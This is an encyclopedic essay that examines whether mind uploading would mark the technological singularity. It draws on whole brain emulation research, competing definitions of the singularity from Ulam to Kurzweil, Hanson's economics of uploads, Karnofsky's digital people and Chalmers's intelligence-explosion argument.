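# Whether mind uploading marks the technological singularity

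## What mind uploading is and what "singularity" has meant

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of scanning a person's brain and running a working model of it on a computer, so that the model remembers, thinks and behaves as that person would. The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point beyond which technology changes so fast, or passes to minds so much more capable than human ones, that people today cannot foresee what follows. Both ideas have followers among computer scientists, futurists and science-fiction writers, some of whom treat them as a single event. Nobody has yet uploaded a person. Whether the first upload would mark the singularity depends partly on what uploading would achieve and partly on what "singularity" means, since writers have given the word at least nine meanings.

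### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The engineering behind uploading is called whole brain emulation. It means building a computer model of a brain from its scanned parts and their connections, so that the model behaves as the brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, is the early account that most later work relies on. It divides the task into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and simulating that very large model.

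In the usual plan, the scan destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The images have to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and the thinnest nerve fibres, which can be 50 nanometres wide or less. The Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. By late 2025, scientists had complete connectomes only for very small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly.

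A connectome is a diagram of which neurons connect to which. To simulate a brain from one, a modeller also needs to know how strongly and quickly each neuron responds to its inputs, and how those responses change with use. The modeller therefore has to choose equations for the neurons and synapses and find numbers to put in them. The simplest model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, while more detailed ones divide the cell into compartments and track the flow of ions through its membrane. The model also needs rules for how synapses change strength, because without them the emulated brain could not learn in the way the original did. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), modellers get the numbers for these equations by recording activity in living brains, but passive recording is often not enough to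 determine them. Researchers also have to switch particular neurons on or off and observe how the rest of the network responds.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much of this information a scan alone can supply. Sandberg and Bostrom expected modellers to set the parameters from scan data. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop, objected that its white paper dealt almost entirely with capturing structure and neglected system identification, which means working out how an unknown component behaves from its inputs and outputs. He made this objection in *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Later developments seem to support Koene. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, now describes turning connectome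 data into a working model as the field's primary challenge.

Running the model means storing the state of every part and repeatedly updating it. A brain also needs something to sense and something to move, so the plan includes either a simulated body, probably in a simulated environment, or a robot. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as a success even if it runs faster or slower than the original brain. Its speed-up is the time the emulated mind experiences divided by the time that passes outside.

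Sandberg and Bostrom define "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". They treat the brain as a system with a state x(t) at each moment. The state and the inputs I determine the next state through a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the state determines the outputs through a rule g, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model with its own rule F simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model could meet this standard exactly, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny initial differences would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

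The distinction rules out some things that people loosely call uploads. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

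Whole brain emulation is feasible only if there is a level of detail below which the brain's finer workings make no functional difference, an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have such a level, since one can reproduce what their programs do without modelling the currents in their chips. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the necessary level for the brain somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Two were more hopeful that coarser models would be enough, and two thought that early emulations might have to go down to the states of protein complexes.

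### One person's brain, or just a human brain

Strictly speaking, an upload is a running emulation of one particular person's brain, with that person's memories and character. A model can emulate a human brain well without being an upload of anybody. Sandberg and Bostrom make this distinction in a series of success criteria. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. An "individual" emulation is more like the original brain than like any other, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Higher levels include emulations that can fill a human social role, such as a job, and emulations that have conscious experience of the same kind as the original. The highest level is an emulation that could correctly be described as a continuation of the original person. Sandberg and Bostrom did not examine these higher levels because they found them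 poorly understood and hard to test.

People's different hopes for uploading require different things of an emulation. Faster research and economic growth need emulations that can learn and do skilled work, and a generic human brain is enough for that. The first emulated workers might well come from scans of particular people, because copying a trained engineer is quicker than educating a blank emulation. But output would depend on the engineer's skills, and it would make no difference whether the engineer had survived or the copy remembered a first day at school. Someone who hopes to outlive their body would gain nothing from a brilliant emulation of a stranger, but might get everything they wanted from an emulation unfit for any job, provided it really was the same person.

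Sandberg and Bostrom list the two hopes separately among their reasons for pursuing emulation. Under economics they put the impact of "copyable brains", without saying whose brains. Under benefits to individuals they put back-up copies and "digital immortality", provided that emulating particular brains is possible and affordable and that concerns about identity can be resolved. The technical demands may differ too. John Fiala, a workshop participant, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual would require at least a model of spiking neurons with changing synapses. Others thought the model would also need to include the electrical properties of the cell membranes.

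At its strictest, the social-role criterion requires that people who know the emulated person cannot tell whether answers come from the person or the emulation. That would be enough for colleagues and customers, but it would leave personal identity in doubt. The criterion for personal identity is whether the person about to be scanned could rationally care about the emulation's future as their own. MIRI's interviewer chose the social-role criterion for the conversation with Koene to avoid questions of consciousness and identity.

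### Definitions from Ulam to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*, in which he recalled a conversation with the mathematician about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He did not put the sentence in quotation marks, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves extremely irregularly. The passage is about the speed of change and does not mention thinking machines.

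The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea of a singularity, though he never used the word. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and later writers treat his argument as the core of the singularity.

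Good also thought that building the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. By contrast, Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that one can emulate a brain by knowing its parts and the local rules by which they change, without understanding how intelligence arises from them. They concede that some functional understanding is needed, if only to know which data matter. A team might therefore build a thinking machine by emulation and learn little about how to design a smarter one.

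Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. In a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*, reprinted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* under *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon "create intelligences greater than our own". History would then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge expanded on this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might come about, none of them uploading: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very intimate links between people and computers,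 and biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he said, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did the most to spread the term, and he loosened its meaning. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he described "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its effects so deep, that human life would be "irreversibly transformed". The period would change the ideas that people use to give meaning to their lives, from business models to the human life cycle, "including death itself". This definition is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's, since it describes a period rather than an event and its defining feature is the pace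 of change. It doesn't mention greater-than-human minds, but Kurzweil's forecast includes them. When asked on the book's website what the singularity is, he began with nonbiological intelligence matching and then far surpassing human intelligence, and only afterwards mentioned tiny robots in the body and "vastly extended longevity".

### Nine meanings and three schools

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg wrote that the word "singularity" had "an unfortunately large number of meanings" and sorted them into nine.

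| Meaning | What the singularity is |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces a mind smarter than any human one |
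| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | Life shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans or AIs succeed humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both rewards and instability until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when speeding up turns into slowing down |
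| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time |

Sandberg found few if any people who thought infinite progress plausible. The other meanings of "singularity" are still taken seriously, though some conflict. In the inflexion-point sense, the singularity is when acceleration ends, which is nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil's readers expect. The meanings also differ in scale, since one writer may picture a single system advancing rapidly while another pictures the whole world economy. Some authors also combine meanings. For example, Sandberg classifies Vinge under the prediction horizon but notes that Vinge's essay draws on several meanings.

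Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped to found MIRI, had already made a shorter list in an essay that MIRI (2007) published. He described three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim. The accelerating-change school holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the acceleration is smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky identifies with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than humans would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that they would make it completely unpredictable. The intelligence-explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further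 improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop the process.

In Yudkowsky's view, the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming a steady pace where the intelligence-explosion school expects a sudden leap.

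None of these accounts defines the singularity by uploading. Uploading is absent from Sandberg's nine meanings, Yudkowsky's three schools, and the blogger Nikola Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012), which collects sixteen definitions from 1847 onwards and leaves the seventeenth to readers. Of the sixteen, only Kurzweil's might include overcoming death, and it mentions death only as one of the things that will change. In another, the futurist Michael Anissimov wrote that the original idea was greater-than-human intelligence speeding up progress, with "No life extension".

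Some definitions of the singularity leave room for mind uploading. Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence, which Danaylov reprints, does not specify what the superior mind runs on, so an enhanced upload could qualify. Sandberg's phase transition would cover a society in which emulated people had replaced biological ones. Vinge (1993) came closest to including uploading when, in the last part of the magazine version of *Technological Singularity*, he imagined a time when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged". He called this an essential feature of the singularity and of the stronger kind of superhuman mind, and thought immortality would then be within reach. But he expected these things after the singularity, which superhuman intelligence would already have brought about.

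The meaning of "singularity" could have changed since the latest of the three lists of definitions was published in 2012, but recent usage is consistent with them. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, declared that the singularity had arrived, although no human had been uploaded.

### Three ways to "mark" a singularity

To claim that uploading "marks" the singularity is to claim one of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

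Mind uploading may mark the singularity by definition, if "singularity" simply means the point at which human minds first run on computers. On this reading, the singularity would have happened if a laboratory emulated one volunteer, at enormous cost and a hundredth of normal speed, and nothing else in the world changed. The reading should be judged by how people use the word, and the definitions above give it little support. Anyone may stipulate a new meaning, but Yudkowsky's complaint about the inflexion-point definition would then apply. He asked what made the inflexion point interesting apart from its definition, and he thought a thesis needs premises and a conclusion.

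Uploading may instead mark the singularity by causing it. Suppose a company emulates an able chip designer and makes a hundred thousand copies, which design faster chips and then run faster on them. If that loop ends in superintelligence or in an economy that doubles every few months, uploading will have started the singularity. Brain emulation appears in none of Sandberg's nine meanings of "singularity", but he concludes that growth would probably become extremely rapid if "mental capital" became copyable, whether as AI or as emulated brains. This doesn't depend on whether anyone survives uploading, and a generic emulation with the right training would do as well as an upload. It depends on how fast emulations run, how much they cost to copy, and what other bottlenecks remain.

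Uploading may also mark the singularity by being a sign of it, as falling ash is a sign that a volcano has erupted. Suppose human scientists try for decades to scan and model a human brain and fail, and a superintelligent AI then does it in a year. The first upload would be good evidence that the singularity had come, even though it had not caused it. The more likely people are to succeed without such help, the weaker this evidence would be. The singularity could also come without any uploads, since a superintelligence might have no reason to upload anyone.

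The causal reading and the sign reading require different timing. Uploads must arrive before the singularity to cause it, but after it to be a sign that it has come. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the possibility that uploads would come after the singularity as early as 2008, when they named AI as a technology that might overtake brain emulation.

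## The case that uploading marks the singularity

Few people have said outright that uploading is the singularity, and most of those who have were journalists. In June 2013 the Russian multimillionaire Dmitry Itskov held a conference in New York, Global Future 2045, at which Kurzweil spoke. TheBlaze's *Google Futurist's Mind-Blowing Predictions About the Future of Technology* (2013) reported that Kurzweil expected people to upload their entire brains by 2045, and added, "Such an event is known as the 'singularity.'" Tanya Lewis, who covered the same conference for Live Science, distinguished Kurzweil's view from Itskov's. She described Kurzweil's singularity as technology surpassing human brainpower and creating a kind of superintelligence. She wrote that Itskov and other transhumanists, people who hope to take humanity beyond its biological limits, interpreted the singularity as digital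 immortality through uploading, but she reported no argument from them for using the word this way.

Critics have made the same connection to mock it. *Waiting for the Rapture*, part of IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report on the singularity, describes a "creed" whose followers expect to upload their consciousness and never face death, which is why people call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* describes a sequence that starts with brain chips and ends with uploaded psyches, which makes uploading a result of the singularity rather than its beginning.

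Among writers who have worked on the subject at length, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, comes closest to claiming outright that uploading marks the singularity. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he described a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and thought that human-level machine intelligence could produce one. He guessed that the best chance of getting such a machine within a century was to "simply focus on copying the brain". Together, these passages imply that emulated brains are the most likely cause of the next singularity. Futurism's *New Insights On When Humanity Will Reach Singularity*, a short review of his later book *The Age of Em*, omits Hanson's qualifications and says he predicts that the singularity will come from emulated brains, not AI.

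None of these writers defends the whole claim in one place, so a defender has to assemble the case from people who argued for its parts. The most important part comes from Hanson's 1994 essay.

### Hanson's dawn

Hanson wrote *If Uploads Come First* (1994) for *Extropy*, a transhumanist magazine, after nine years in AI research. He did not use the word "singularity" in it, although Vinge commented on his drafts.

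The essay begins by supposing that designing an intelligent system from scratch turns out to be one of the hardest design problems people ever face. Computers would then match the brain's raw computing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think like a person. Machines might beat people at many particular tasks in the meantime, but human labour would remain essential, meaning that losing a substantial part of it would substantially reduce an economy's output. Most people would still work for a living, and people's ability to work would still make up most of the world's wealth.

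If neuroscientists learned to model the brain's small units, such as synapses or cells, they could emulate a brain in the way Sandberg and Bostrom later proposed, even without knowing how the brain as a whole is organised. Hanson compared this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new machine or language without redesigning it. A programmer can do this without understanding how the program works, provided they understand the language it was written in. Hanson thought adequate models of the units must exist, because physics and biochemistry are finite and local and brain states survive small disturbances, but he granted that the models might be hard to find. Koene's complaint about the neglect of system identification concerns this step of finding the models.

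The resulting upload would act as the original person did, so it would have the same skills. Hanson thought that even crude artificial eyes and fingers would be enough for jobs such as writing novels or doing mathematics, and that better robot bodies or virtual reality would let uploads do most other jobs. His argument does not depend on whether uploads are conscious. An upload must behave as if it has feelings, because the original brain behaved that way, and he expected many people to believe that it has them.

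Hanson argued that some people would agree to become uploads even if scanning destroyed their brains. Investors could profit by paying for the scans, since uploads could earn wages. Once investors began paying, companies would make uploads in significant numbers. Hanson called the day this started the "dawn", a "sharp transition with clear and dramatic consequences".

Copying would make the transition sharp. A copied upload would start work with everything the original had learned, without the childhood and education a new human worker needs. So the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for them, as long as somebody paid and no government stopped it. Hanson expected total wealth to rise and wages to fall.

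Every step of the argument from the wages onward depends on the opening condition. Investors would pay to scan a contract lawyer (Hanson's example) because no cheaper source of legal skill exists. Hanson wrote that if somebody had already built loyal AIs as capable as people, there would be hardly any point in working. There would then be little point in paying for an artificial worker copied from a human one. People might still want to buy uploading for themselves, but nothing in the essay suggests that such purchases would transform the economy. The essay's predictions therefore apply to a world where human minds are still the scarce resource, a condition that looks much less likely to hold in 2026 than it did in 1994.

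### Digital people and copyable minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explored the consequences further in his 2021 blog essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. His central case is a computer simulation of a specific person living in a virtual environment, perhaps made by uploading. His term "digital people" is broader than "uploads" because it also includes entities quite unlike us that could still be seen as humanity's descendants. He assumes that digital people would be conscious, have human rights and be able to do most human jobs, and then asks what would change.

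Popular culture concentrates on digital immortality, which Karnofsky calls "small potatoes" beside the other effects. He had already argued that an imaginary machine for copying people, the Duplicator, could make an economy that now doubles every few decades double every year or month. Digital people would have a larger effect because they or their owners could also change the speed at which they run. One person could make hundreds of temporary copies, set each to a different approach to a problem, keep the most successful and copy that one. Copying would also let social scientists run experiments they have never been able to run. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy practise it for years, compare the copy with the original, and know that no other difference between the two explained the result.

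Karnofsky also expected what he calls lock-in, meaning that a society of digital people could be far more stable than any human one. Regimes today end partly because rulers age and die. A digital ruler would not have to, and whoever controlled the virtual environment could program it to return to an earlier state whenever power was about to change hands. He found this disturbing, though he noted that the same method could protect basic rights permanently. His essay gives a great deal of weight to the political effects of rulers not dying, and little to the individual's hope of survival.

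Two of his remarks limit how far his essay supports the case for uploading in particular. He thought that any technology offering extreme control over people's experiences and the ability to duplicate minds would have similar consequences, and he chose digital people because they make those consequences easy to imagine. He also expected advances in AI to come first and lead quickly to digital people or something equally significant.

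Sandberg's remark about copyable "mental capital" has the same limit, since it covers AI as well as emulated brains. It rests on the growth models he reviewed, in which even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. In one model, a larger population invents more and better technology supports a larger population, until growth becomes infinite at a finite date. He took such infinities as a warning that conditions would change, not as a forecast. Copyable minds would let the population in that model grow very fast, whether they were AIs or emulated brains.

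### The argument as premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. Put together, their claims look like this:

1. Uploads could run faster than biological brains, other people or the uploads themselves could copy them, and they need not die.
2. Throughout history every human mind has run at about the same speed, has taken many years to raise and train, and has ended in death. Uploading would break each of these conditions.
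3. A break of that kind in the conditions of human life is what "singularity" means.
4. So the arrival of uploading marks the singularity.

Speed and copying support the case under definitions that concern the pace of change. More minds, thinking faster, would do more research and other work each year, which fits both Sandberg's "accelerating change" and Hanson's sudden departure from earlier trends. Speed and copying could also contribute to Good's intelligence explosion, but only if the uploads spent their time designing better minds. Yudkowsky expected that sort of feedback. In a 1998 discussion on the Extropians mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he listed uploaded humans alongside AIs among the things that would make progress depart entirely from the human trend.

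The absence of death does little to satisfy any of those definitions. It does fit Kurzweil's, in which the transformation changes mortality along with everything else, and the phase transition on Sandberg's list, because a society whose members never had to die would be organised unlike any before it. It is also the only part of the argument that needs uploads in the strict sense, since generic emulations would be enough for the rest. This is awkward for the argument, because Karnofsky thought this part mattered least.

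The third premise is the weakest. In 1846 surgeons in Boston showed that ether could prevent the pain of an operation, which had been as fixed a condition of human life as any, yet nobody calls that a singularity. A defender has to add that breaking such a condition must also change how everything else happens. Speed and copying probably pass that test, since nearly everything people produce takes human thought. Personal survival might not. If a few thousand rich people became uploads and lived quietly in a data centre, they would have escaped death without much effect on anyone else. Karnofsky's argument about undying governments is the best reason to think that the end of death would matter on a larger scale, but such governments would require whole societies of digital people.

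The argument best supports the causal reading of "marks", through its points about copying and speed. It supports the definitional reading only if the third premise correctly describes what "singularity" means, and few people besides Itskov's circle and some journalists use the word that way. Even then, uploading would be one way of causing the break, not the break itself. The argument does not support the sign reading, which requires uploads to arrive after the singularity. Karnofsky's expectation that AI would lead to digital people would be better support for that reading.

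### A slow and costly first upload

If uploading marks the singularity, the obvious date for it is that of the first successful upload, though that upload might do little beyond making headlines. If it ran at a hundredth of normal speed, it would need more than a month of continuous computing to get through an eight-hour working day, on hardware that only a large laboratory could afford.

Hanson's dawn avoids this difficulty because he dates it from the start of investment. The test is whether an upload earns more than it costs to make and run. Suppose running one at normal speed costs $10 million a year, the person could earn $100,000, and the price of computing halves every two years. Nobody would copy uploads for profit until the price had fallen a hundredfold, which would take about thirteen years. The cost of scanning matters less, since one scan can supply any number of workers. In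 the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson imagined the first machine costing many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. In 1994 he had suggested that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs.

The time between the first upload and the dawn depends on which of the necessary technologies arrives last. If computing power is last, the first upload will be slow and expensive, and uploading will spread gradually as prices fall. If scanning or modelling is last, computers will already be cheap, and the first upload could be a fast, affordable worker. Hanson expected models of the neuron's parts to take longer than either computers or scanners. The view at Carboncopies that modelling is now the main challenge fits that order. He also argued that political delays to uploading would make the transition more sudden, because computers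 would keep improving in the meantime.

This answers the objection but somewhat weakens Hanson's larger argument. The longer modelling takes, the more sudden the arrival of uploads would be, but AI researchers would also have more time to build human-level machines by other means, which would remove the reason to invest in uploads. For uploads to arrive both suddenly and before other human-level AI, modelling must be hard enough to be completed after computing becomes cheap, yet easier than designing a mind from scratch.

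Even with investors paying, the transition would take time. Hanson pointed out that most people learn a job by working alongside others who know it. Early uploads would work with ordinary humans and manage physical processes designed for human speeds, so running much faster than normal might not justify the cost of the extra hardware. Whole communities of uploads would find it worthwhile to speed up together only once uploads made up much of the economy. Futurism's reviewer reports Hanson's estimate that the transition would take about five years, which is very fast by the standards of economic history but hard to date to a single day.

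### Minds we already know

The other difficulty is that uploads might not make the future unpredictable. Vinge places the singularity at the point where we can no longer foresee events because minds greater than ours are shaping them. An upload is a human mind with human motives, which people have a good deal of experience with.

Hanson's own work is the best evidence for this objection. He can forecast the world of uploads in such detail because he assumes they are people responding to prices. In the 1994 essay he worked out that fast uploads would find computers slow and use them less, that space travel would seem slower and more daunting to them, and that fear of kidnapped copies might lead them to fit their skulls with self-destruct devices. He calculated that a body able to keep up with a mind running 260 times faster than normal would be about 7 millimetres tall and would give off enough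 heat to glow in air. In 2008 he predicted that uploads would "fall in love, gossip, argue, make art, commit crimes", and that if docile minds proved the most productive, trillions of copies of a few very docile people might do most of the work. *The Age of Em* extends these forecasts to a whole book, which he described in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, as an analysis of what the world would look like "at least for a while" if emulations were the first cheap human-level AI.

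If these forecasts are any good, the arrival of uploads is not a prediction horizon. Hanson chose the word "dawn" partly for this reason. He wrote that most of the future fades into a fog of possibilities, and that uploading interested him as an exception because he could see it more clearly than the period leading up to it. In the mailing-list discussion, Yudkowsky teased him in mock-biblical prose for believing that the singularity would proceed "at a rapid but knowable pace, like all other revolutions".

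These forecasts are detailed, but nobody can check their accuracy yet. Karnofsky drew much of his essay from *The Age of Em* but still found the book "overly specific" in many places, and he doubted that a real world of digital people would have much in common with the one it describes. He and Hanson also reach very different forecasts from nearly the same technology. Hanson foresees a crowded market in which most uploads earn just enough to keep running. Karnofsky foresees anything from a society without disease or poverty to permanent dictatorship, and thinks events in the early years could irreversibly determine the outcome. A future with such different possible outcomes is not very predictable in the sense most people care about, even if each outcome is easy to understand.

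Predictability is also a matter of degree for minds much greater than ours. Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list, observed in the same discussion that a butterfly knows nothing of human society but correctly predicts that it should keep away from people. He thought that humans might likewise predict some simple facts about how posthumans would behave. If he was right, we can say something about a world of superintelligences as well as a world of uploads, so this ability does not completely separate the two.

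Vinge gave uploading qualified support. He told the list that he had not written the scenario off, and that it had the "special virtue" of avoiding most people's impossibility arguments. In its most conservative form, though, it would give only "weak superhumanity", meaning a faster version of the same mind. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", and immortality would do no more for them than the original blueprint allowed. Still, he wrote, "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist." He then ranked the four outcomes he thought most likely, and uploading was not among them.

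Uploads need not stay in that conservative form. Hanson expected their era to end when human-level AI became cheap enough to compete with them, or when researchers understood the brain well enough to change it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of a mind. He wrote that it seemed "particularly hard to project beyond this point", which places the limit on prediction at the end of the upload era rather than its beginning. The two might still be close together in calendar time, because he thought the era could feel long to fast uploads while very little time passed outside.

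## The case that superhuman intelligence marks it

Several of the best-known writers on the singularity place it at the first appearance of minds smarter than any human one. Hanson's forecasts stop at or near this point, roughly when researchers learn to change emulated brains substantially. On these writers' view, uploading might help produce such minds, or such minds might make uploading possible, but the arrival of uploads is a separate event even if both happen in the same year.

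### Why smarter minds would matter so much

Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, and that this would start an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his reasoning does not depend on the date.

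Vinge reached a similar conclusion from evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can imagine the results of different actions, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that technology able to run such imagined trials much faster would bring a change as radical as the one that separated people from other animals. He put this in terms of speed, but the comparison works better as an argument about kinds of mind, because people did not get ahead of other animals by thinking the same thoughts more quickly.

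He also wrote that if smarter minds never came, computers would become very powerful, but their improvement would then level off because nobody could automate the design work needed to take them further. People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". Uploads could do some of that design work, which is a good reason to take them seriously as a route to the singularity.

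Uploading was not among Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, but he did not think the route mattered much. In his 1983 *Omni* piece, which the magazine Mindplex excerpts, he wrote that nobody could yet predict the exact means and that it was "not important", since working in silicon or DNA would make little difference to the result. Ten years later he guessed that amplifying human intelligence with computers would be much easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. Uploading has the same advantage, since it also starts from a working mind. It could therefore be a fifth route if the resulting mind were superhuman.

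### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's reasoning its most careful statement. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the word for an intelligence explosion of Good's kind, whether or not thinking also gets faster. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, which makes it roughly what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

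1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He thought a lack of motivation was a more likely obstacle than a lack of ability.

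Chalmers uses brain emulation to argue that there will be AI. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, as the parts of other organs do, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. The emulation would behave roughly as a human does, so it would count as AI. Anyone who rejects this argument has to hold that the brain is more than a machine, that nobody will manage to emulate it, or that the emulation would not be intelligent. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle holds that an emulation might act intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because systems with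 superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

Chalmers gave a second argument for AI, from evolution. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets. Anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve must live on one of those planets, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is weak evidence about the difficulty. Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries in a paper also titled *The Singularity*. He granted that such worries raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role, and he gave emulation the primary one.

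Emulation is central to the argument, but only as evidence that machines can reach human-level intelligence. It could serve that purpose even if nobody ever emulated a brain, because another method might reach that level first. Chalmers mentions machine learning and artificial evolution as possibilities. It also wouldn't matter whose brain was emulated, or whether the emulation remembered being anyone.

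Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ is hard to apply to brain emulation. He bases the step on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Most software is extendible in this way. If a learning algorithm produces a machine of human intelligence, its designers can probably improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Having babies also produces human intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Chalmers puts brain emulation closer to having babies, because making an accurate emulation more accurate brings it closer to the original brain but doesn't make it more intelligent than that brain. According to a report in The New Atlantis, he said in a talk that emulation is not an extendible method, but in the paper he says only that it is not obviously one.

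Chalmers still thought that emulation could speed up the arrival of AI+. Emulated researchers running on fast hardware or working in large groups might find an extendible method sooner than biological ones. Engineers might alter emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or learn enough from studying them to design something better. Each of these routes requires more than emulation, so he concluded that if emulation plays a role, "some other path to AI+ will be required to supplement it".

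Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by induction for the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some ratio δ. If every machine can in turn build one that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the sequence will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, on some sensible measure, and each generation improves by 10 per cent, the machines reach it in 49 generations.

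This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead shrink from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubted that they would set in so early. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He added that even if returns did shrink, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce "at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion".

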